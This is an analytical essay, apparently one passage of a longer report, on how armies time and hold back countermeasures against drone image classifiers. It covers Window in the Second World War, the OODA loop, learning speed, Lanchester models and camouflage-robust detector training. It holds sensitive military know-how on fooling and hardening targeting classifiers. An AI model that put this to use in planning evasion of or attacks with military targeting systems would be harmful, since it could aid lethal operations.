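Saving a countermeasure becomes a serious problem for the defender when a few battles matter much more than everything else. Suppose nine occasions in ten are ordinary supply runs with stakes of 1.2, and one in ten is a major battle with stakes of 10. At a stealth of 0.4, the opponent does best to use the pattern every time, and it has only a 16 per cent chance of still working when the next major battle comes. If faster retraining lowers the stealth to 0.1, the opponent does best to save the pattern for the battle,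 and the chance rises to 36 per cent. The pattern's overall value falls by about a tenth, so faster retraining still helps the defender on average, but it makes the defender more than twice as likely to face a working countermeasure in a major battle.

The defender may be able to discourage the opponent from saving patterns by also changing the model when nothing seems wrong. An unused pattern is then more likely to stop working, which lowers its persistence. At a persistence of 0.4 (the third row of the table), the threshold drops to 0.15, and the opponent has little reason to save anything. Routine retraining on known patterns may not have this effect, so the defender would probably need one of the costlier resets described earlier, such as a different sensor.

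All these results assume that the stakes on one occasion are independent of the stakes on the next, but in a war, a major battle today makes heavy fighting tomorrow more likely. Axelrod notes that in a broader class of models the best rule may not be a simple threshold, so the numbers can suggest the direction of an effect but are not forecasts.

### Why Britain waited to use Window

In the Second World War, Britain held back a very effective radar countermeasure for well over a year after testing it. The countermeasure, called "Window", consisted of metallised strips that bombers dropped in bundles. If the strips were cut to the right length for the German radar, a bundle weighing a few pounds spread into a cloud that returned an echo much like a bomber's. An operator could in principle tell the two apart, because the cloud drifted with the wind while the aircraft moved at hundreds of miles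 an hour, but had only a few minutes to do so.

Winston Churchill (1950), in *The Hinge of Fate: “Window” Reduces Bomber Losses*, writes that in 1937 his scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann prompted him to propose “Window”, strips that blind radar, but that nobody tested the idea until early 1942. Bomber crews then wanted to use it at once. Fighter Command wanted to keep it secret at least until Britain had an antidote, because the Germans could copy the strips and blind British radar.

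Churchill met the heads of both commands on 22 June 1943. They guessed that the Germans had already thought of using Window strips. The German bomber force was shrinking while British attacks on Germany grew, so Britain now stood to gain more than it would lose if both sides used Window. The experts expected it to cut bomber losses by more than a third. The meeting agreed to release Window as soon as German imitation could no longer harm the operations in Sicily, and gave the highest priority to countermeasures against it at home. Bombers first dropped Window over Hamburg on 24 July.

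The Germans had held back too. After the war the British learned that a German technician had made a similar proposal, and that Hermann Göring had impounded the papers and forbidden anyone to mention it. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* attributes both delays to each air force's fear of what the strips would do to its own radar.

Part of this history fits the threshold model. Window kept its value while unused, and a raid that scattered strips over Germany could hardly keep them secret, so persistence was high and stealth was low. But the model counts only the loss of the resource, whereas Fighter Command feared imitation. That can be added as a cost, c, which the owner pays at each use:

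s − c ≥ w(P − S)V

In the example with a stealth of 0.1 and a persistence of 0.8, an imitation cost of 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.49. The June 1943 decision seems to have resulted more from a fall in that cost, as the German bomber force declined, than from a rise in the stakes.

It is harder to judge whether the delay was worth it. Churchill thought that Britain had released Window "at about the right time", but he had made the decision himself and admitted that the argument continued. British losses fell to nearly half for some months. He also claimed that they never returned to their earlier level, which is hard to reconcile with early 1944, when losses were so heavy that Bomber Command withdrew a third of its bombers from operations. By then the Germans had overhauled their defences, partly by tracking the bombers' own transmissions. An earlier release would have saved crews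 in 1942 and early 1943, but it would probably also have started the German recovery sooner.

Imitation by the enemy is a concern for only some countermeasures against classifiers. Russia loses little if Ukraine copies its zebra stripes, unless Russian drones rely on similar models. A decoy that fools both sides' software is a closer parallel to Window.

### Reserve modes and reserve models

Radar designers also build in modes that operators hold back until war. A radar has to transmit in peacetime for training and air surveillance, and foreign aircraft and ships record its signals for their threat libraries. Operators keep a wartime reserve mode, such as an unusual frequency or pulse pattern, out of those libraries by not using it in peacetime.

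A radar's reserve mode has low stealth because using it broadcasts it to every receiver in range. If the SA-20 that an F-35 failed to identify in 2022 was using such a mode, the surprise lasted only until personnel updated the jet's data.

A defender can also keep an image model in reserve. It might rely on different features from the fielded model, or use a thermal camera or an unused sensor setting. The opponent cannot test paint patterns against a model that has never flown, and can learn only about the model on board from a captured drone. When the defender deploys the reserve model, patterns tuned to the old one may stop working all at once.

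But the case for waiting is weaker for an image model than for a radar mode. A camera does not broadcast the model that interprets its pictures, and truck crews have trouble inferring anything from their losses. A better model may therefore remain effective long after its release, which Axelrod and Iliev call high stealth. With a stealth of 0.7 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is only 0.12, and the defender should use the model on 88 per cent of occasions. Holding it back would mean missing trucks every day that it could have found, even though the opponent would be slow to discover the model once it was in use.

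The risk that an enemy captures a drone carrying a new model could affect whether a defender should hold the model back. The defender could reduce this risk by first using the model only on the ground computers that receive the drones' video. This wouldn't work for an attack drone that has to recognise a truck after losing its radio link, because it needs the model on board.

### What can go wrong with a reserve

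A truck crew can't easily test a secret pattern, because a trial like the earlier one of 588 journeys would show it to the defender hundreds of times. An opponent who holds a pattern back without having captured a model can therefore only guess whether it will work. Laboratory tests on a substitute model improve the guess, but the pattern would still get its first proper trial in the important battle.

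The defender can test a reserve model more privately by running it on video its drones have already recorded. This would show whether the model still recognises new types of truck and how many civilian vans it flags, but not whether it fits on every version of the drone or whether front-line units can install it during an offensive. Installation time matters because a reserve model that takes five days to reach the force can't help on the first day.

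Patterns held in reserve also stop working over time, and the owner may not notice. At a persistence of 0.8 per month, a pattern has an 11 per cent chance of still working after ten months in storage. Even an opponent who follows the best threshold in the table's second row will lose about 12 per cent of its working patterns before using them.

An opponent is unlikely to save countermeasures through a long peace, because they may stop working before they are needed. Axelrod credits William R. Harris with pointing out that if the yearly risk of losing a resource is constant, the risk of losing it between one important event and the next is greater in peacetime, because such events are rarer. A paint pattern with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each month has only a 7 per cent chance of surviving a year. Its owner might as well use it now, perhaps to push the other side into spending money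 on the wrong defences. The countermeasures that remain at the start of a war are more likely to be ones that last for years, such as a radar mode that nobody has recorded, than paint tuned to a model that changes every month.

Those durable tricks are also missing from a defender's record of successful updates. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because a potential attacker may be waiting for higher stakes. If a defender has corrected 20 countermeasures in five days each, the record covers only those that opponents were willing to reveal. The ones held back may require a new sensor rather than new training images. Opponents may also release several at once. If six appear on the first day of a war and the same team corrects them one after another, still taking five days for each, the last correction arrives on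 day 30 and the average wait is 17.5 days.

An opponent that fields no new countermeasures is not necessarily holding any in reserve, though. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which studies attackers who target internet users in general, argues that they avoid the work of deploying a new attack until they expect to gain more from it than from their existing ones. It finds that the most successful strategy is to update the arsenal slowly with a few easy additions. An army may likewise leave last year's paint on its trucks because it has other priorities, especially if the old paint still seems to work.

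### Exploiting an opponent's outdated knowledge

An opponent who learns slowly gives the defender another reason to plan when it makes changes. *When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) shows this with a ranger who protects rhinos in two equally important areas and can guard only one each day. If she chooses at random, she finds half of the poachers' snares. She can do better if the poachers revise their plans only every two weeks, based on her most recent patrols. For the first two weeks they act on last year's random patrols, so she still finds half of the snares if she guards only the first area. The poachers then move to the second area, and she moves there on the same day and finds every snare. Over the month, she finds 75 per cent.

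The equivalent for a classifier is to alternate each period between a model that covers green paint and one that covers stripes, while the painters respond to the model they studied in the previous period. By the time striped trucks appear, the drones are carrying the stripes model. But this works only on painters whose information is out of date. Once the switching is established, the ranger catches all the poachers who rely on her previous patrol and none who know the current one, so regular switching beats random patrols only if more than half of the poachers rely on the previous patrol. The painters might also notice the alternation.

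Fang and colleagues generalise the example by letting each poacher respond to a weighted average of recent patrols:

believed patrol = α₀ × current patrol + α₁ × previous patrol + α₂ × the one before + …

The weights add up to 1. If α₀ is 1, the poachers know the current patrol plan exactly, as standard models assume, and planning ahead has no particular benefit. In simulated games with 100 poachers and ten areas, planning one round ahead clearly beat a fixed plan when α₀ was below one half.

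Planning can also lead to permanent postponement. In one of the paper's examples, the poacher always sets snares in the area that the guard left unprotected in the previous round. If one payoff is set at 100, the guard can collect 100 now and 2 in the next round, or 3 now and 100 in the next. A guard who plans only two rounds at a time prefers the second plan, because it totals 103 instead of 102. But the guard makes the same calculation in the next round and postpones again, so the income stays at 3 per round, while alternating between the areas would have averaged 51. An army can make the same mistake if it keeps delaying the release of its reserve model.

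The other danger is underestimating how much the opponent remembers. When the simulated poachers gave equal weight to the two previous rounds, the defender gained almost nothing by alternating between two patrol plans, because the average of the two was always the same. When the defender assumed that the poachers remembered three rounds but they remembered four, the poachers could exploit the defender's plan. Overestimating their memory did much less harm. In these simulations, the defender knew how much weight the poachers gave each past round, or had a close estimate, and each game lasted 100 rounds of 30 days, or more than eight years. A drone unit would have to guess how old the painters' knowledge was, and one newly captured drone could bring them up to date.

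## Does the side with the faster decision cycle win?

An army that holds back a model or a paint pattern is slow on purpose. Many American military thinkers recommend speed instead, and they often cite John Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Boyd, a fighter pilot, spent his retirement briefing audiences on why some forces win. He published almost nothing, and Air University Press issued his slides two decades after his death.

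Boyd first wanted a fighter aircraft that could gain and lose energy faster than its enemy while outturning it, so that the pilot could choose his fights and make a pursuer overshoot. He then generalised the idea, arguing that to win, a force should work at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, get inside the enemy's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, usually called the OODA loop. In this cycle, a force observes by gathering information, orients by interpreting it in the light of experience, culture and training, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the result.

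Boyd saw finishing the cycle first as a means of changing the situation so quickly that the enemy's picture of it no longer matched reality, which would make the enemy overreact to some events and underreact to others. He also wanted to slow the enemy down by hiding or distorting what it could observe. For the owner of a classifier, the equivalents are shortening its own update delay and lengthening the adversary's adaptation delay.

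INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, describes "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as an over-simplification of Boyd's work. In one of his charts, reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), the survivor is whoever "can handle the quickest rate of change." A force can handle rapid change without making the most changes. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, adds that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

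### Operating speed and learning speed

Operating speed is the pace of action within an engagement. For example, a drone's software takes in a video frame, scores the objects in it and adjusts the flight path many times a second. Learning speed is how fast a force changes its equipment and methods between engagements, including by retraining classifiers.

Boyd's last sketch of the OODA loop, from 1995, labels a decision a hypothesis and an action a test, and the result can change the orientation that produced them. In a classifier, the trained model serves as the orientation, because it interprets new images according to old ones. That orientation stays fixed while a drone is in flight, and only retraining changes it. Boyd also wrote that people who never reorient, and rely on theories drawn from one range of information, find it harder and harder to deal with anything that moves outside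 that range. A classifier trained without images of striped trucks has the same problem when one appears.

Running a classifier faster does little to counter an adversary's adaptation. If a drone has a 50 per cent chance of recognising an ordinary truck each time it looks, and the looks are independent, four looks give it a 94 per cent chance of detecting the truck at least once, so a processor that fits in more looks helps. But if stripes on the truck push its score below the detection threshold in every frame, the drone will miss it however many times it looks.

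Two 2026 reports from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, attribute the advantage to different kinds of speed. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu (2026) uses the term "hyperwar" for fighting in which AI, sensors and software compress the OODA cycle to machine speed, and the advantage goes to the side that can process information, command its forces and strike with greater speed and scale. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark, Crone and Patt (2026) expressly do not rely on faster decisions within an engagement. They argue that a brilliant tactical decision helps one unit once, and that an enemy countermeasure can undo it at any moment.

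Fast decisions and fast learning can help each other, since a force that fights more engagements collects more images, but they can also conflict. According to *From Reliability to Fit*, the speed and quality of decisions often compete, and only speed is easy to measure. The article describes vehicle classifiers as a relatively easy case, because people can at least in principle check an identification afterwards and retrain a faulty model. That check is part of the learning cycle, so it may come too late to change the decision about that vehicle.

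### The Hudson argument for learning between engagements

Clark and colleagues describe their concept, Adaptation in Contact, as a closed loop. Technical intelligence and contact with the enemy produce data, which developers use to update tactics, software and equipment. The force then validates the changes and deploys them before the enemy can react. They claim a military that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with superior firepower and equipment.

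Clark and colleagues argue that when every army can buy digital sensors, cloud computing and software-defined radios, a new weapon gives its owner only a short lead, and the lasting advantage comes from how fast an organisation can rearrange the technology everyone has. They compare this with the nineteenth century, when railways and telegraph lines crossed every major European country but only Prussia built the organisation to exploit them in war.

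Prussia's armies won because they could move and concentrate troops faster than their enemies could react. This supports the argument's claim that organisation decides what an army gets out of technology that its enemies also have, but it doesn't show that Prussia learned faster from one battle to the next.

The Black Sea is a more relevant case. Ukrainian teams kept changing the hulls, payloads and software of their uncrewed attack boats, using data from each mission. Clark and colleagues credit this "primitive learning engine" with keeping the Russian fleet out of open water. According to Kasapoğlu, Ukraine's first publicly reported attack with such boats came on 29 October 2022, eight months into the full-scale invasion, and damaged at least two ships in Sevastopol. Kasapoğlu also reports that by 2026 Ukraine had destroyed or damaged roughly 30 per cent of the naval forces built around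 the Black Sea Fleet.

But Kasapoğlu also gives other reasons for the success. He considers satellite communications decisive, because they let operators on shore steer the boats throughout a mission. The sea is small enough for a boat to reach Sevastopol from Odesa in under 12 hours at only 15 knots. Small workshops could build the boats, whereas Russia needed shipyards to replace its ships. Ukraine might have done much worse if it had never changed its first design, but neither report shows when Russian defences began to work against each version. Without that information, nobody can separate the effect of learning speed from the effects of satellites, geography and cheap boats.

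In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark himself qualifies the claim of decisive victory. He said that the war in Ukraine had become a stalemate partly because the Russians had started to adapt too. He added that the spread of technology makes decisive results hard to achieve, and pointed to Iran, which could still close the Strait of Hormuz after weeks of American precision strikes. If both sides can improve how they learn, a lead in learning may be as temporary as a lead in weapons. The evidence from Ukraine fits the more modest claim that fast adaptation can save a smaller force from defeat.

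Clark and colleagues' advice on what armed forces should build is less disputable. They identify three barriers in the American system: the separation between those who fight and those who equip them, the separation between military operations and intelligence authorities, and a budget process that pays for predicted needs instead of current ones. These barriers add weeks for classification reviews, months for moving money and years for programme approvals. They propose a set of "digital rails" to address this. One would carry raw operational data to engineers, another would be a simulated environment for testing changes, and a third would be a secure channel that could send approved updates to front-line units within hours.

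For a truck classifier, those steps account for most of the update delay. In the From the Crow's Nest interview, Clark stressed that the whole process has to speed up, because a new idea that nobody can test quickly will go unused. Clark and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They expect that if an army leaves the old bottlenecks in place, AI will only speed up the thinking done within them. This recommendation doesn't depend on the claim about decisive victory, since an army that flies hard drives around will gain from a data link even if learning speed never wins a war.

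Dan Patt, one of the three, also supplied some of the cycle estimates from Ukraine discussed earlier, so the report's agreement with those estimates does not independently confirm them.

### Does constraint make armies adapt faster?

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, seeks to explain differences in learning speed by comparing three ways of acquiring military AI. Western countries prioritise compliance, with long testing and formal certification. Russia, short of advanced chips because of sanctions, puts imperfect systems into combat and improves them there. In Ruzic's account, China combines resources with speed by feeding commercial AI into its armed forces under central direction. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no peacetime army could copy in full.

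The main evidence comes from the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent. According to Ruzic, the manufacturer's engineers respond within weeks when operators report a fault such as insufficient range or a vulnerable radio link.

A Russian claim about a Russian weapon needs independent support, and selective reporting may have inflated the hit rate, because crews have more reason to publish a hit than a miss. If a record contained every hit but only one miss in four, a true hit rate of 47 per cent would appear as about 78 per cent. Even an accurate figure would be little evidence of learning. Showing that would require records of the rate falling after a Ukrainian countermeasure and recovering after a Russian change, with dates for both. Ruzic cites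 no source for the response within weeks, and elsewhere in the article gives adversaries' adaptation cycles as six to 18 months.

The comparison with the West also covers two different kinds of work. Ruzic sets those six to 18 months, which appear to cover changes to existing systems, against the five to ten years that a Western programme takes to bring a new system from concept to deployment. Western manufacturers sometimes modify existing systems quickly too. The article mentions German contractors who send software updates straight to the front in response to combat feedback.

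Constraint is an unconvincing cause even in the article's own examples. China has abundant resources and is supposed to adapt quickly. Ukraine adapts fastest of all, which Ruzic attributes to a threat to its existence. The Lancet uses smuggled American processors, and its makers have had to accept lower quality when supplies were interrupted. Ruzic accepts that scarcity can also degrade a force, and concludes that necessity pushes organisations into choices that a rich one could make voluntarily. That is plausible, but it means the cause is the choice to field early and revise often, and constraint is only one of several possible reasons for that choice.

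*On Lethality* (Hinck, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) finds that attempts to define and measure lethality have been problematic, and proposes a definition that includes learning and adaptation. Under that definition, an army that adapts faster automatically counts as more lethal, so testing the claim that adaptation produces lethality requires a separate measure, such as targets destroyed per weapon launched.

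### A theory that fits every outcome

Boyd introduces his idea with three examples: American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in Korea, the German offensive of 1940 against the defensive thinking of the Maginot Line, and an Israeli commando raid in 1976. In each, the side he saw as faster won. These examples illustrate his theory but don't test it, because a test would also need the cases in which a faster side lost.

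Frans Osinga's 2005 study of Boyd includes a blunter criticism, which *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020) reproduces: "There is no OODA loop." The critic argues that armies observe and act continuously and make decisions now and then, so there is no cycle for anyone to get inside. This is a strong objection to the popular drawing of four arrows in a ring, which Boyd never drew, according to Hammond. Boyd's own sketch has feedback between the stages and a path from orientation to action that skips the explicit decision.

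The criticism does expose a measurement problem, because "cycle time" could mean either the time between releases or the time needed to produce one model. The two can differ because developers can collect images for the next model while testers are still checking the current one. A team that releases a model every week may need six weeks to produce each one.

The richer version of the loop is harder to refute, which is a weakness in a theory. Hammond calls it "a shorthand for life itself." *Boyd's OODA Loop* notes that taking longer to decide has sometimes been an advantage, and that slowing the tempo is common in unconventional wars. The theory can therefore explain a fast side's win as getting inside the enemy's loop and a slow side's win as knowing when to wait. A claim about exposed share is narrower, and it would be false if the defender's update delay fell, the adaptation delay stayed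 the same, and the share did not fall. The claim does not cover whether a lower share wins the battle.

### Numbers, production and training

A well-known mathematical model of combat gives numbers a great deal of weight. Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, dates it to 1914, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester used it to illustrate the value of concentrating forces. Let B and R be the sizes of two forces, and let b and r be the rates at which one weapon on each side destroys enemy weapons. Then

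dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

The two sides are evenly matched when bB² = rR². Because the force sizes are squared, a force half the size of its enemy needs weapons four times as effective to match it.

This model can represent learning speed through its effect on effectiveness. Suppose both armies use drones with classifiers and develop countermeasures. The fast side takes 7 days to update its model and 14 to find a new countermeasure, while the slow side takes 42 days for each. The fast side's drones are then exposed to a working countermeasure 14 per cent of the time, and the slow side's 75 per cent. The table shows how large a slow army the fast one could match if the fighting lasts many rounds.

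| A working countermeasure reduces a drone's effect by | Fast side's average effect | Slow side's average effect | Size of slow army that the fast one can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 63% | 1.2 times its own |
| 90% | 87% | 33% | 1.6 times its own |
| 100% | 86% | 25% | 1.9 times its own |

Even when a countermeasure disables the drones completely, this large lead in learning doesn't make up for being outnumbered two to one. That result depends on Lanchester's square law, which assumes that every weapon can engage any enemy weapon. Under his linear law, which suits a series of separate duels, the same lead would let the faster-learning side match an army 1.5 to 3.4 times its size. Kasapoğlu calls Lanchester's formulas powerful but narrow, and they aren't suitable for forecasting a war. They do show that a speed advantage has to be multiplied by some other factor before it can be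 compared with a numerical advantage.

An attacker can also defeat a defender who has nothing left to learn by producing more weapons than the defender can stop. In May 2026, according to Kasapoğlu, Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities, about twice as many as a year earlier. A Shahed-type drone costs $20,000 to $30,000, while a Western interceptor costs from about $450,000 to $3.7 million. Ukrainian crews already know the Shahed well, but their difficulty is running out of interceptors.

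Frequent change also uses up training time. If a crew needs a day of instruction for every change, weekly changes take up 14 per cent of its time and monthly ones about 3 per cent. A new classifier may need less than a day, but the operators still have to learn which mistakes it makes. In the From the Crow's Nest interview, the host, Ken Miller, also raised maintenance, recalling that American forces tend to rush new equipment into the field without building it for long-term upkeep. Clark agreed that this becomes a bigger problem if much of the force is always changing. He proposes keeping a standard force with ordinary training and supply, and adding units tailored to each region, with manufacturers doing more of the maintenance for those units.

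### Noise and deception

A team that reacts quickly has to act on few observations. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of trucks, and reviewers check its results on 25 trucks a day. Even with no countermeasure in use, the measured rate will fall at least ten percentage points below the true one on about 11 per cent of days. A team that began an update after every such day would start about 40 needless updates a year. If it pooled a week's 175 trucks instead, chance would produce a drop that large less than once a decade, but the team might notice a real countermeasure several days late.

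An enemy can produce such signals deliberately. Half of Boyd's method was to distort what the enemy observes in order to provoke overreaction. In the From the Crow's Nest interview, Clark similarly recommends that American forces display systems or behaviour they wouldn't use in combat, to push an enemy's development in a bad direction. A slow bureaucracy might never respond to such a feint, so a force that retrains within days of seeing a new paint scheme is a better target for tricks like the staged wrecks described earlier.

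### A quick fix for one brigade

Clark and colleagues define the advantage they want as change across a whole force, so a clever repair in one workshop would not meet their standard. *Adaptation War* (2025), from SCSP, another American think tank, adds that learning depends as much on combining insights from different sources as on how fast they spread or how deep they go. For example, if one brigade sees only stripes and another sees only swirls, someone who has pictures from both is more likely to realise that the model relies too much on plain green paint.

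When one unit uses a corrected model early, the opponent can also adapt before the other units receive it. Suppose a brigade installs the model on day 3 and the remaining units receive it at a steady rate until day 60. The opponent notices the change on the brigade's front, or captures a drone there, and has a new countermeasure across its fleet 14 days later, on day 17. By then only about a quarter of the remaining units have the correction, and the rest will install a model that the opponent can already counter. Trying a new version in one unit first as a precaution carries the same risk, so the trial should be short or take place where the opponent is unlikely to learn much from it.

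Clark and colleagues want several development loops for different missions, so that slow programmes do not hold up quick ones. This should speed up local fixes. It also makes the few services the loops share more important, because an attack-drone developer in one loop may lack images that a reconnaissance unit in another has collected.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

The American war in Iraq produced a well-known contest of this kind. Insurgents set off many of their roadside bombs by radio, using parts from devices such as mobile phones and garage-door openers. When American forces put jammers on their vehicles, bomb-makers turned to buried wires, pressure plates and infrared sensors, which need no radio signal. Ukraine and Russia later adopted fibre-optic drones, also to avoid jamming.

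The sequence shows that both sides adapted, but it doesn't show that the faster one came out ahead. Casualty totals depend on armour, patrol routes, raids on workshops and the number of bombs, as well as on the jammers. In a hypothetical example, insurgents plant 1,000 bombs in a month and wound 300 soldiers, then plant 2,000 in a month after the jammers arrive and again wound 300. The number wounded per bomb has halved, but the total has not changed. A commander who looks at the total and an engineer who looks at the wounded per bomb will disagree about who is winning, and neither measure shows how quickly each side adapted.

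A proper test would require dating each new trigger and jammer update in several regions and checking whether harm per bomb fell further where updates came sooner. The comparison could still mislead if commanders sent the newest jammers first to the most dangerous roads, because the regions with the quickest updates would then also have the heaviest losses.

Two weapons jammed in Ukraine allow a crude comparison. JDAM bombs received improved guidance within a few months and still hit most of their targets for much of the year, while the Excalibur shell went without a working fix and became nearly useless. The weapon with the faster update did better, as the theory predicts. But Excalibur may have been harder both to protect and to fix. If so, that difficulty explains both the lack of a fix and the poor results.

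Clark gives a newer example in the From the Crow's Nest interview. American forces first used expensive interceptors against Houthi attacks, then learned to use guns, electronic warfare and cheaper defences. He gives no dates or interception rates, so the example shows that learning made the defence more affordable, but not what speed contributed.

### When a shorter cycle pays

The value of a quick correction depends on whether the developers have diagnosed the failure correctly, how much of the force receives the fix, and how long the fix works before the opponent counters it. Suppose that a correct fix on every drone would raise the share of trucks found by 30 percentage points, and that the next countermeasure arrives 14 days after any release. A careful team releases its model on day 12, with a 70 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis, and reaches 80 per cent of the drones. Its expected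 gain is 0.7 × 0.8 × 30, or 16.8 points, until the countermeasure arrives. A hurried team releases on day 7, with a 50 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis, and reaches 50 per cent of the drones, so its expected gain over the same length of time is 7.5 points.

| Release | Correct diagnosis | Drones reached | Gain while it works | Average gain over the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, day 12 | 70% | 80% | 16.8 points | 9.0 points |
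| Hurried, day 7 | 50% | 50% | 7.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Careful, day 7 | 70% | 80% | 16.8 points | 11.2 points |

The hurried team has a shorter cycle but a worse result. Going faster would not close the gap, because even an instant release would average no more than 7.5 points. When the quality of the work stays the same, shortening the cycle by five days adds 2.2 points.

If the opponent replies after three days instead of 14, the careful team's average falls to 3.4 points for a release on day 12 and 5.0 for one on day 7. Saving those five days then makes a larger proportional difference, but each correction improves detection for only three days and takes the same labour and testing.

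## Can a defender depend less on retraining?

A defender can also limit the damage a countermeasure does while it is working. Suppose a model finds 80 per cent of plain trucks and 40 per cent of painted ones, and the update and adaptation delays are both 14 days, so the exposed share is 50 per cent. If every truck carries the paint whenever it works, then

average loss = exposed share × loss while exposed

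which is 0.5 × 40, or 20 percentage points. Halving either factor halves the loss:

| | Exposed share | Painted trucks found | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Update delay cut from 14 days to 4.7 | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Paint loses half its effect | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Halving the exposed share here means cutting the update delay by two thirds. A defender who takes 42 days would have to update in 8.4 days.

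If a countermeasure is half as effective, the opponent needs roughly four times as many truck journeys to confirm that it works. But the defender's reviewers also need more footage to spot the smaller drop in detection, which may lengthen the update delay.

### Training on appearances in advance

Developers can vary the training images before any opponent changes what the model sees. They can change colours, blur pictures, cover parts of a vehicle or render it from a 3D model against different backgrounds. If green no longer reliably indicates a truck in the training set, the model has to use other features, such as the outline. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this diversification, and warn that conditions nobody anticipated may still fall outside the range the varied images cover. They also review methods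 that train a model to ignore whatever differs between groups of images, such as summer and winter scenes. These methods are harder to apply to a detector, because the vehicle fills only a small part of the picture and the background dominates the comparison between groups.

The closest experiment to the truck problem comes from TNO and Radboud University. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then used Qwen, an image-editing model, to add branches, netting or multi-spectral coverings (meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor). As a crude alternative, they drew black bars across the photographs. They tested every version of the detector on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. The scores are mean average precision,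 which reflects both whether the detector names the right vehicle and how well it places the box around it. A perfect score is 100.

| Images added in training | Plain vehicles | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
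| Edits by Qwen tuned on real camouflage | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Camouflage lowered the original detector's score by 29.8 points. Training on the Qwen edits recovered 13.1 of them, close to half, with no real pictures of camouflage in the training set. The black bars recovered 5.8 points, so part of the gain came from making the detector recognise partly hidden vehicles. This part is the most likely to help against a disguise that nobody predicted.

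The preparation was wrong for multi-spectral coverings. Qwen had probably seen few of them and drew them badly, and the detector did no better on real ones, perhaps worse. After Stein and colleagues tuned Qwen on 14 real examples, the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8, but the scores for foliage and netting fell. They ran each set-up three times and the results varied by several points, so the smaller differences in the multi-spectral column could be due to chance.

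The test is easier than a drone's job in one respect. Its photographs are close-ups from the ground that usually show the vehicle clearly, so the detector mainly had to tell similar types apart. Stein and colleagues also knew which kinds of camouflage they would test, whereas a developer has to guess. Their combined score does not show how many civilian vans the better-prepared detector would flag.

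*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) found over 103 training runs with synthetic images of camouflaged objects that aiming the preparation at whatever is hardest for the model did no better than choosing at random. It also found that 50 of the 76 images in a standard camouflage test set were altered copies of training images in two other collections. A defender who tests a prepared model on such a set would overestimate how well it handles anything new.

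Real images of military equipment are scarce because relevant events are rare and access to the equipment is restricted (*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, 2026). Radar developers therefore rely heavily on simulation. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes training in which every pass through the data uses new random values for resolution, background clutter, sensor noise and the target's position. The program also randomly deletes some of the strongest reflections so that the classifier can't depend on a few bright points that an opponent might cover.

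The opponent can respond by looking for an appearance outside the range the defender prepared for. Qwen's weights are public, so the opponent can generate the same kinds of camouflage, train a substitute detector on them and test what it still misses. This takes more skill than painting stripes, and an appearance that fools the substitute may not fool the real model, particularly if the defender has a reserve model trained on other variations.

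### Adding a class from a phrase or a few pictures

An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector turns each label and each region of a picture into a list of numbers, then gives the region the label whose numbers are most similar. Developers train it on huge collections of captioned pictures so that matching words and images get similar numbers. Its owner can then add a class such as "truck with black-and-white stripes" by typing it, without retraining the model.

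Detectors that rely on text alone to specify their targets have performed poorly on aerial images. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five such detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 80 categories of object. The best one found 25 per cent of the objects, and 69 per cent of its detections were false. All five had learned mainly from pictures taken at ground level, where a car's wheels are visible. One detector also did better when it had to consider only the categories present in each image. Its combined score for missed and false detections improved about 15-fold, though only from 0.5 to 7.4 per cent. A drone that needs only a handful of categories would face less confusion between them than this benchmark creates.

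The best detector was also slow. It processed 8.5 images a second and had 428 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The fastest processed 65 images a second with 26 million parameters but found only 2 per cent of the objects. *VK-Det* (2025), a detector designed for aerial images, reached an average precision of 30 per cent on categories new to it, though on a different, easier benchmark.

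Example pictures work better than names for detecting new types of military vehicle. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that lets the user supply pictures of a new class, which the model converts into numbers and averages. On overhead images of military vehicles, its average precision was 1.0 per cent from class names and 22.0 per cent from 32 examples. An older detector scored 10.4 per cent from names alone, so the advantage of examples is smaller than the first two figures suggest. On a standard set of aerial images with everyday categories, the newer detector's score rose from 65.5 with one example to 76.4 with eight, then levelled off. It scored higher from names, at 81.3, probably because words like "bridge" and "ship" are more common in captions than the names of military vehicle types.

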